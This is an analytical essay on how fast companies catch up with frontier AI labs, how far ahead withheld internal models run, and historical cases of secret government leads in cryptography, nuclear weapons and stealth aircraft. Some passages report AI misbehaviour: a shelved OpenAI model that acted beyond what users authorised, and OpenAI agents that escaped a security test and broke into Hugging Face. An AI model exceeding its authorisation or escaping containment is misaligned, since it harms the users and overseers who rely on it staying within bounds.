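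Counting back 122 days from the announcement gives 3 May, but Fortune says that xAI selected the Memphis site only in June. Some of the work must have started before xAI chose the site, or at least before outsiders knew of the choice. xAI also saved time by moving into an empty factory. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would need about 140 megawatts, but the regional power authority did not approve a 150-megawatt supply until November. In the meantime, xAI used gas turbines brought in on trailers. So 122 days is roughly how long it takes to fit out an existing building when the chips are on order and the owner is willing to generate power on site rather than wait for the grid.

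Grok 3 came out in February 2025, nine and a half months after work on the cluster began. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* gives the smaller version of the model an ECI of 140, less than three points below o1. The best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so

2.7 / 14 × 12 ≈ 2.3 months

is a fair estimate of how far behind it was. In July 2025 Grok 4 went to the top of the Intelligence Index, 28 months after Musk founded the company. OpenAI took the lead back with GPT-5 a month later.

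Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, has had mixed results since then. In March 2026 it was second in Arena's voting with 1,495 points, eight behind Anthropic, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Under the Elo formula, that gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's model only 51% of the time. In July the company released Grok 4.5, which Musk called "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was a fair description, since Grok 4.5 scored 54 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

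But Grok 4.7, which followed in September, scores only 35 on the new version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*. That is 30 points behind the leader. The new version's harder tests explain some of the fall, and Grok 4.7 still beats Gemini 4 Carbon at office work. xAI had also lost half of its twelve founders by February 2026.

### Xiaomi

Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and electric cars. It set up a language-model team in 2023 and published its first notable model, MiMo-7B, in April 2025. Later that year it hired Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models. In a June 2026 copy of the Intelligence Index (MEO Advisors, *AA Intelligence Index*, 2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 53.8, slightly above xAI's Grok 4.3 and about eight points below the leader, Claude Opus 4.8.

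In September Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, became the highest-scoring open-weight model, about a point ahead of its nearest rival. It had lost that position by late October, when models from DeepSeek and Z.ai tied for first among released open-weight models on the new index, with a score of 32 compared with 58 for the overall leader. Xiaomi's progress is good evidence that a company from another industry can catch up with the best open-weight developers in about three years, but it has not come as close to the closed models as Meta or xAI did.

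### Apple, Amazon and Microsoft

Apple has more than enough money to compete. In its 2025 financial year it spent about $90 billion buying back its own shares, seven times its capital spending. It announced a more capable version of its assistant, Siri, in June 2024 and postponed it the following March. In Apple's own comparison from June 2025, its larger model did worse than GPT-4o, which was then a year old. A month later the head of Apple's language-model team left for Meta. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini.

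Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power, but its own Nova models, introduced in December 2024, have competed mostly on price and speed. The top six models in Artificial Analysis' October ranking came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models, and until October 2025 its contract kept it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in March 2024, and 17 months later it released MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100 chips. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they delivered about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the compute estimated for GPT-4. The model entered LMArena's ranking in 13th place.

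Amazon, Microsoft and Apple are weaker evidence than they seem that large firms can't catch up by spending. Amazon and Microsoft had good access to frontier models through their partners, and little reason to commit everything to their own. Apple chose to spend relatively little on data centres. Llama 4 is better evidence, because Meta tried to lead and had the resources to do it.

### What money had to be combined with

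Every company that caught up had a large supply of chips, but so did Amazon, Microsoft and, when it made Llama 4, Meta. The companies that caught up also had people who had already trained strong models. xAI's founders came from places such as OpenAI and DeepMind, Meta later hired a new team from rivals at extraordinarily high pay, and Xiaomi recruited from DeepSeek.

How well a research organisation works is harder to measure, and outsiders usually have to judge it by its results. Google needed to merge two laboratories that had been competing for the same chips. Meta put its AI teams under new leadership within months of Llama 4, though most of its chips and many of its people were the same. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, credits the recovery to "very rigorous scientific work" as well as computing power. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Meta had produced Llama 4 after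 a year of spending without that work.

Meta was also free to fail. It gave up on a model it had already advertised, went a year without a release and increased its spending. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he didn't have to persuade the other shareholders. Musk had similar freedom at xAI. An agency that has to defend its budget every year would find it harder to write off a failed model and ask for several times as much money.

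### How rapid is rapid?

None of the seven companies produced a competitive model in less than about nine months, and Meta managed that only because it already had chips, data and years of experience. xAI took about as long to build Colossus and train Grok 3, also with an existing team, but it needed almost two years counting from its founding. A rich firm that starts from nothing and does everything well should therefore expect to take about two years to join the leading group. That estimate is optimistic, since Xiaomi took three years.

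Only Google and xAI took first place on either index, each 28 months after the start date used here. Google's first lead on the ECI lasted sixteen days, and xAI's first lead on the Intelligence Index lasted about a month.

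## How far ahead are the models that laboratories keep to themselves?

The rankings that Google, Meta and xAI have climbed cover only released models. Developers usually have a newer model in training or testing, so the best AI in existence is nearly always a *withheld model*, one that a developer has trained but the public cannot use. Staff often work with early versions while training continues, so the length of time a model is withheld depends on the starting date chosen. The intervals below start from the earliest public evidence of a working version, or from the end of training where that is the only date available.

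### GPT-4 and LaMDA

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It spent much of the seven months in between testing the model and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. ChatGPT came out during this period, running on the older GPT-3.5, so its first users were talking to a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. On the day GPT-4 was released, Microsoft revealed that the chatbot in its search engine, Bing, had been running on it for five weeks, which meant that some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it.

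Google waited much longer with LaMDA, a model built for conversation. It showed LaMDA at a conference in May 2021 but didn't open Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version, until 22 months later, in March 2023. Google worried that a chatbot that made things up would damage its reputation. LaMDA became famous in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that it was sentient, but hardly anyone outside the company could try it. Despite the delay, reviewers mostly found Bard weaker than ChatGPT. Google could wait, as DeepMind could when it kept quiet about Gopher for a year, because no rival had a popular chatbot. It released Bard within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

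### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for a withheld model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems, and published the card on 7 April. According to the card, the model could find *zero-day vulnerabilities* (security flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploit them without human help.

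Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it judged that the model would help attackers too much, although its safety policy did not require this. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. The first recipients were a small number of government agencies, banks and other firms in the United States and Britain, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, and by May the NSA was using it too. For a few months, some agencies had a better model than the public did, but a company had built and announced it, and banks also had access.

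In June, about three and a half months after its staff had started using Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which gave the public similar general ability with safeguards on dangerous subjects. Anthropic has kept separate restricted and public versions since then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific work Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and the difference comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The gap is much wider for attacking computer systems, because Anthropic still reserves those abilities for organisations it has vetted.

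### Astra and its successors

The public first learned what OpenAI's Astra could do from its results in mathematics. Willison (2026) reported that by 1 August 2026 "an internal version of Astra" had solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no major progress for at least a decade. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

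Six days later OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development and expanded its testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirms that Astra had reached that level and describes the extra safety work. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

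OpenAI gave selected organisations access to Astra on 3 September, and paying users were due to follow within days, according to The Next Web (2026). That first release came 33 days after the first public evidence of the model, though OpenAI must have had it for longer. OpenAI initially gave the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that by December Amazon's cloud service was offering eligible customers a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber.

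OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says people had expected it in October. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back because its researchers had raised concerns, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". In other words, it sometimes did things that users had not asked for or allowed.

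OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). That was 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The public waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra than if the expected October release had gone ahead.

### The model behind the mathematics

OpenAI already had a stronger model when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 8 September, five days after the rollout began, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the proof came from an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which had been in training since 28 August. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same unreleased model.

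The model found the proof on 5 September, after eight days of training. Pre-training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI almost certainly built on a model it already had. On 28 August, OpenAI had restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra after pausing it for safety reasons. The matching dates suggest the mathematics model came from that run, although OpenAI does not say so in either post.

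OpenAI said it announced the result to inform people about the pace of progress and to prepare them for upcoming models. It has said less about why it is keeping the model internal. The model was still in training in September, and OpenAI said it wanted to understand the model before deciding how fast to continue. Nobody outside the company appears to have had access to it, but other people can still check the proof because it is written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

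The proof is strong evidence that OpenAI had a better model than it sold. How much better is harder to tell, because the effort was also enormous. The group of agents that found the proof included about 10,000 copies working at once, and they wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. At the $40 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, that would cost

130,000 × $40 = $5.2 million.

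Few customers would spend that much on one question, so some of OpenAI's apparent lead over the public may come from how much computing power it can use on a problem. GPT-6 Astra might have achieved more with the same resources.

### What a few months are worth

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the frontier moves during a delay by roughly

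15 × (months withheld) / 12 points.

The table applies this rate to the models from 2026. If the developer never released a withheld model, the end date is the release date of a comparable or later model.

| Withheld model | Earliest date | Public alternative | Interval | Frontier movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | Fable 5, June | About 3.5 months | 4.4 points |
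| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August or before | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | At least 33 days | At least 1.4 points |
| Mathematics model | 28 August | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November, at the earliest | At least 81 days | At least 3.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September or before | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | At least 50 days | At least 2.1 points |

The row for the mathematics model assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as good as that model, which may overrate Astra. In early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still describing the company's "next class of models" as yet to come.

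Four points is slightly more than the difference between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, from that November. Users who switch from one to the other may notice the improvement, particularly on hard tasks, but the newer model is far from a different kind of technology. A lead as large as GPT-5's over GPT-4, about 24 points, would take more than a year and a half to build at this rate.

These figures are averages, and a single model can improve on its predecessors by more. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview was a larger jump than most of its earlier releases and put the company above its previous trend. The model's initial lead over public models was therefore probably larger than the delay alone implies, especially in cybersecurity.

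The delays also put developers who are trying to catch up further behind. An agency that relies on open-weight models would be about six months behind the best released models. If the leading laboratories' internal models are another one to four months ahead, the agency would be about seven to ten months behind the best models in existence.

The table can include only models that somebody has disclosed. Fortune (2026) mentions another unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named and has since deactivated. The public knows about it because it played a key role in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laboratories may well have other models that nobody has disclosed, so the true intervals could be longer than the ones in the table.

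### What makes the wait longer or shorter

Safety testing usually adds weeks, unless it finds something the developer has to fix. The review before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview took a day. With Astra, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, strengthened its security and retrained the model to respect restrictions.

Restrictions on dangerous uses can last much longer, since the risk remains after testing ends. Developers often respond by releasing the model with some abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable. Governments can also intervene. Anthropic lists a period when Mythos 5 was unavailable, after which export controls were lifted and some American organisations regained access. But a restriction loses much of its value once an open-weight model has the same abilities. Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.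 If that lag also applies to restricted models, anyone would have been able to download something like Mythos Preview by about November.

A developer also needs enough chips to serve a new model to millions of people. In the spring Anthropic had outages and rationed access to Claude at busy times, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Anthropic gave cybersecurity as its main reason for withholding Mythos Preview, but a wide release would also have further strained a service already short of capacity. OpenAI decided to close its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for a model code-named Spud, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*.

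Competition, however, discourages laboratories from withholding models, because a withheld model brings in little revenue and customers can switch to a rival. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 soon afterwards. Fortune (2025) reports that selected customers had been testing it for "several weeks". The model was therefore already finished when Altman declared the code red, so competition may have hurried the release but cannot explain how OpenAI built it.

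Leaks make it harder to keep a model's existence secret. The press knew the code names of both GPT-5.2 and Spud before OpenAI released them, and an internal memo revealed that Spud had finished pre-training. Such leaks do not give anyone access to the model, but rivals learn what to expect and may release their own models sooner.

### Could internal use widen the gap?

A laboratory can use a withheld model to help build the next one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where they worked, adds that such systems may exist only inside the companies. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and valuable, so a company that can automate their work makes faster progress and may gain more from keeping the model to itself than from selling it to competitors.

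If AI research assistants doubled the rate of progress, the gap could grow without companies withholding models any longer than they do now. A three-month delay would put the internal model 7.5 points ahead instead of 3.75. A company with a larger lead would also have more reason to extend the delay.

OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, a category for models that can substantially help with AI research. Astra also did much better than its predecessor on a test of how quickly a model can train a small language model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as the first model at the High level that the company had released externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

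By contrast, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, even though the model had improved faster than the earlier trend. It concluded that the model did not meet the company's threshold for automated research, which is the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic was judging its own product, and said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

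The released models do not show one company pulling away either. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly the same score on Epoch AI's index in November. This is only limited reassurance, since an index of released models would miss an acceleration until the companies released the resulting models. But both companies would have to hold back their best work at the same time to hide an acceleration, while competing for the same customers.

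AI agents can speed up research by writing code and proposing experiments around the clock, but many experiments still have to run one after another, on chips that could be serving customers. The gap between internal and public models is therefore most likely to widen at companies that can afford enough chips for both.

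## When were secret government programmes really ahead of the public?

AI companies usually keep a new model to themselves for a few months. Governments have kept some discoveries secret for years, and people who suspect there is a hidden military AI often cite these cases. The best examples come from cryptography, where British and American insiders knew important mathematics long before anyone published it, and from two engineering programmes, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft.

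### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret *key*, which sets how the cipher scrambles the text. Armed forces needed vast numbers of keys, and distributing them securely was expensive. Hannigan (2016) says this cost led James Ellis, who worked at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, to look for an alternative. Hannigan was GCHQ's director when he gave this account in a speech, *Front doors and strong locks*.

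Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that the recipient of a secure message had to know some secret in advance. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report proposing that the listener add noise to the line while the speaker talked. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the listener could subtract it because he knew what he had added.

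Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way. One night in bed, he proved in a few minutes that they could in principle. In his scheme, the recipient picks a random number, looks it up in an enormous public table and sends the sender the result. The sender uses that result and a second public table to scramble the message. Only somebody who knows the random number can unscramble it, using a third table. Ellis set out the proof in a paper of January 1970, but the tables were far too big to build.

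Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. He had studied number theory and worked out the basics at home in one evening, he told the mathematics magazine Chalkdust in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes only their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number M and calculates

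C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so N is 33. The message 2 becomes 8, because 2³³ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 33. The recipient can use the primes to turn 8 back into 2. An eavesdropper would have to work out the primes from N, which is easy for 33 but extremely slow when the primes have hundreds of digits.

Their colleague Malcolm Williamson devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. The two people openly choose two numbers, say 3 and 17. One secretly picks 6 and sends 3⁶ mod 17, which is 15. The other secretly picks 7 and sends 3⁷ mod 17, which is 11. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, mod 17. Since 11⁶ mod 17 and 15⁷ mod 17 are both 8, they share the key 8 without having sent it. With large enough numbers, an eavesdropper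 can't feasibly work out the key.

Outsiders soon found all of this independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea in June 1976 and published the same key-exchange method as Williamson's that November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a method almost identical to Cocks's, now known as RSA. GCHQ did not disclose its work until December 1997. Diffie accepts that GCHQ made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

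GCHQ had the general idea of public-key cryptography almost six and a half years before outsiders did, and had RSA a little over three years before them. Williamson wrote up his key exchange in August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs, but he had thought of it well before he wrote it up.

GCHQ gained very little from being first. It seriously considered using Cocks's method but found it too expensive, because it needed special hardware and would still have been slow. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, notes that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone called the STU-III, did not appear until the 1980s. Ellis says the work began with the burden of managing keys, so Schneier goes too far in arguing that GCHQ never saw its discovery as a way to manage them. But GCHQ did not foresee how much strangers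 would need to communicate securely, for example to shop online, and Cocks admits that he didn't either. He learned that outsiders had rediscovered his method when he read about it in *Scientific American*.

### The cipher that IBM strengthened in secret

The longest lead in cryptography involved a commercial product. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect the messages between its cash machines and its computers. In 1977 IBM's cipher became a US government standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It scrambles 64 bits (zeros and ones) at a time with a 56-bit key, in sixteen rounds. In each round, it combines half of those bits with part of the key and looks up the result in eight small tables, called *S-boxes*.

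*Differential cryptanalysis* is a way of attacking such ciphers. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the difference spreads. DES combines text and key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If a and b are the two texts and k is the key, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference going into an S-box without knowing the key. Some output differences then occur more often than chance would suggest. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example where one output difference appears for 8 of 32 input pairs, when chance would give 2. The attacker can work out the key by following a chain of likely differences through the rounds.

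Don Coppersmith had helped to design DES. He reveals that IBM's team knew about this attack by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to make such chains very unlikely. For the best chain that attackers later found, each pair of rounds has a probability of 35/8192. The attack has to follow the chain through twelve rounds, so the probability of success for one pair of messages is

(35/8192)⁶ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

An attacker would therefore need around 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, far too many to be practical.

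IBM published the DES cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the NSA, it decided that explaining them would reveal a powerful attack and weaken America's advantage over other countries. Some outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES, but the unexplained design choices actually protected it against that attack. Bert Den Boer published some of the same ideas in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, after it had been secret for about sixteen years. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, soon published their own papers.

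IBM was a private company, so the government did not have this knowledge to itself. Coppersmith does not say whether IBM or the NSA found the attack first. The secret lasted as long as it did partly because IBM agreed to keep it.

### The attack that DES had not been strengthened against

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a researcher at the Japanese company Mitsubishi Electric, published another attack. *Linear cryptanalysis method for DES cipher* describes how to find a simple equation linking certain bits of the message, the encrypted text and the key. The equation is true slightly more or less than half the time. One message reveals almost nothing about the key, but the imbalance becomes visible over an enormous number of messages, much as thousands of tosses reveal a slightly unfair coin.

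*Linear cryptanalysis* needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack on DES, and the attacker only has to know what the messages say, not choose them. Coppersmith writes that IBM's designers made sure no single output bit of an S-box was too easy to approximate with a linear equation. As far as he remembers, they did not use a stronger rule that would also have covered combinations of output bits.

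DES still resisted Matsui's attack fairly well, and collecting enough text for the attack remained very hard in practice. But the missing rule suggests that IBM's team did not know about the attack, even though the NSA gave them technical advice. The NSA may have known and kept it from IBM, since an agency that reads other people's messages might prefer a cipher it could break, but no evidence of this has come out. Matsui (2018) says in *25 Years of Linear Cryptanalysis* that a different cipher, FEAL, inspired the idea. The Japanese telephone company NTT developed FEAL, which was the first commercially successful cipher in Japan. By then, outsiders had new problems to study and reasons to solve them because of commercial products.

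### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was far larger than the work at GCHQ or IBM. The US Army took charge of it in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb about three years later, on 16 July 1945. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. In 1944, its most expensive year, it cost roughly 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced.

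The basic science was public. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and physicists in several countries published papers about it over the following year. American physicists then began withholding their results. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that papers on the subject had stopped appearing and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

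The Army built towns for the project in remote places and told most workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs. This kept the project secret from the American public until the bombing of Hiroshima, but not from Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists used these details to build a close copy, which they tested on 29 August 1949. The American lead had lasted four years and six weeks. Historians often estimate that spying shortened it by a year or two, though the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own reactors.

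The project therefore shows that a state can overtake public science quickly and at great scale. It also shows that a determined foreign government can discover a secret that has been kept from the public.

### Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft reflects so little radar energy back to its source that air defences struggle to detect it. The American company Lockheed flew a small prototype, Have Blue, on 1 December 1977. Its successor, the F-117 attack aircraft, first flew in June 1981 and entered service in 1983. Crews flew it mostly at night from a remote base in Nevada, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988, almost eleven years after the first Have Blue flight. The public already knew the technology existed, because the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, had announced it in 1980.

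Lockheed drew on theory that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published openly in Moscow in 1962. His book showed how to calculate the way an object's edges scatter radio waves. The Soviet authorities saw little military value in it. The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971, and a few years later Denys Overholser, a mathematician at Lockheed, used its equations in a computer program that predicted how much radar energy a given shape would reflect. The program could handle only flat surfaces, which is why the F-117's exterior was made up of flat panels.

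The United States kept its lead after revealing the aircraft. Russia first flew a stealth fighter in 2010 and China in 2011. They needed the right materials, precise manufacturing and years of testing, as well as knowledge of the principle.

| Case | Insiders had it | Outsiders or rivals had it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
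| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 (Soviet Union) | 4 years 1 month |
| Stealth aircraft | December 1977 | 2010 (Russia) | About 32 years |

### Why these leads were possible

In most of these cases, the state was the main or only customer. Blavatnik School of Government (2021) describes encryption as essentially a government domain until about the 1970s. Only governments had a use for an atomic bomb or a radar-evading bomber. DES is a partial exception because banks wanted it, but few of its customers cared about the mathematics of breaking ciphers.

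Hundreds of millions of people use language models, and companies pay to use them for writing code and answering customers. A developer with a better model can therefore earn a great deal by selling it, whereas GCHQ could not have earned much by selling Cocks's discovery in 1973.

The state also employed or controlled most of the experts. The Manhattan Project recruited many of the leading nuclear physicists in America and Britain. Lockheed's engineers worked for a private firm, but the government paid for the work and decided who could know about it. GCHQ was one of the few places that would pay Cocks to do something close to pure mathematics. Most leading AI researchers now work for private companies, which also own most of the computers used for AI. When these researchers change employers, they take what they know with them.

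Secrecy was easier because the work was either small or easy to isolate. Cocks needed an evening and no equipment. The Manhattan Project was enormous, but the Army could put it in guarded towns during a war. A training run like Grok 4's, which used about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, needs a very large site. A state could guard the site, but it would have to buy the chips from a handful of suppliers that also sell to the AI companies.

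A secret lead in AI is therefore most likely to come from a discovery like Cocks's, rather than a project like the atomic bomb. If a government mathematician found a training method a hundred times as efficient as today's, an agency could train a model equivalent to Grok 4 with about 1,450 H100s and 2 megawatts, which it could easily hide. Nothing rules this out, but the state would have to find something that all the companies had missed.

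AI researchers outside government are searching much harder for new methods than cryptographers outside government were in the 1970s. Hellman writes in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that most of his colleagues told him he was crazy to enter a field in which the NSA had spent a fortune for decades. They expected the agency to have found everything already, and to classify anything good he discovered. As a result, few outsiders tried, which helped the agencies stay ahead. In AI, thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better ways to train models, and a method that halved the cost of a large run could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

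The NSA's lead in cryptography seems to have shrunk as these conditions changed. Brian Snow, a former technical director at the agency, said in 2010 that it had held a huge lead over commercial cryptography in the 1980s. He thought the gap had since shrunk to "a handful of years", according to IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief*. Over that period, companies had begun to sell encryption and universities had begun to teach it. This is one insider's impression, but any pride in his agency would more likely have led him to overstate its remaining lead.

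In *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2008) found only scattered and conflicting clues. Edward Snowden's leak of NSA documents in 2013 gave outsiders a much better view. Schneier (2014), in *The NSA is Not Made of Magic*, concludes that the agency's tools were like those the public already knew, only better funded, and that it read coded messages mostly by exploiting badly built software and default keys rather than by using secret mathematics.

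### Reading everything and publishing nothing

Snow also gave the best argument for expecting a state to always be ahead. "We read what you publish, but we do not publish what we study," he told the other cryptographers on the panel (Waters, 2010, *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*). An agency that does this knows everything the public knows, plus whatever it has discovered itself. This can work well, as it did when Lockheed built the aircraft for the United States using theory from Ufimtsev's book, which the Soviet Union had published.

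Shamir, who was on the same panel, was not convinced. He had looked through the titles of hundreds of declassified papers from the NSA's technical journals and found none about public-key cryptography, so he asked Snow whether the agency had been far behind. Snow replied that people who invent the same thing separately don't always give it the same name. This is a reasonable answer, since GCHQ called its version "non-secret encryption", but it does not show that the NSA had such papers.

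An agency also has to recognise which published ideas matter. The NSA followed public research and reported internally on a major cryptography conference in 1992. Aaronson discusses the report in *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?* and agrees that much of the theory academics were then developing was of no immediate interest to the agency. Three of the researchers who developed that theory later won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The NSA may have been right to ignore work it couldn't use, but an agency that reads only for its present needs can miss ideas that become important later.

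The advantage Snow described is also much less unusual in AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all read everything others publish and keep many of their own methods secret. An agency that only read public papers would know less than any of them about training a frontier model. It could try to learn the companies' secrets by hiring their staff, spying or using legal orders, but at best that would bring it level with them.

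GCHQ's public statements fit an agency trying to keep up, though such statements are weak evidence. In its annual lecture, GCHQ referred to an "ever faster pace of model releases" and "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations" (Professional Security, *GCHQ on cyber AI*, 2026).

The old conditions still hold in some narrow areas. Diffie told the panel that intercepting real communications raises a range of problems that outsiders cannot legally work on. A long secret lead is still plausible in narrow systems built for that kind of work.

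## When were secret or announced capabilities misjudged?

Britain's codebreakers and Lockheed's engineers were years ahead of the public. But governments have also believed their rivals had weapons that did not exist, and failed to notice weapons that did. In several cases, anyone can now compare the secret forecast with what the rival actually had. Announcements about computers and AI have misled people in some of the same ways.

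### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet Union flew a new long-range jet bomber, the Bison, at an air display in Moscow. Spectators thought they saw at least 20. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, they had apparently watched the same 10 aircraft fly past in different formations, and those 10 were probably the only Bisons in existence. Because some of any air force's planes are always out of service, American analysts took 20 in the air to mean up to 40 in total.

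By 1956 US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. To get from 40 bombers to 800, analysts assumed a crash programme, because they thought Soviet leaders would want a large force to attack the United States. In a March 1956 estimate, they admitted that the evidence was incomplete, that they were relying partly on their own judgement of what Soviet leaders would think they needed, and that they could not be confident in the result.

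The Soviet factories soon fell behind the forecast. Analysts had expected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears (a larger propeller-driven bomber) by mid-1957. In May of that year, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put the numbers in service at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. CIA officials now doubted their own forecast of 800 bombers, but they advised against correcting it until the next annual estimate because better evidence was on its way. The forecast therefore stood for months longer.

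President Eisenhower's son John, who worked at the White House, compared the 1957 and 1958 estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1957 estimate forecast 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1960, while the 1958 estimate forecast only 100 to 200. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bison bombers in all, and it kept about 100 Bears in service as bombers during the Cold War.

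### The missile gap

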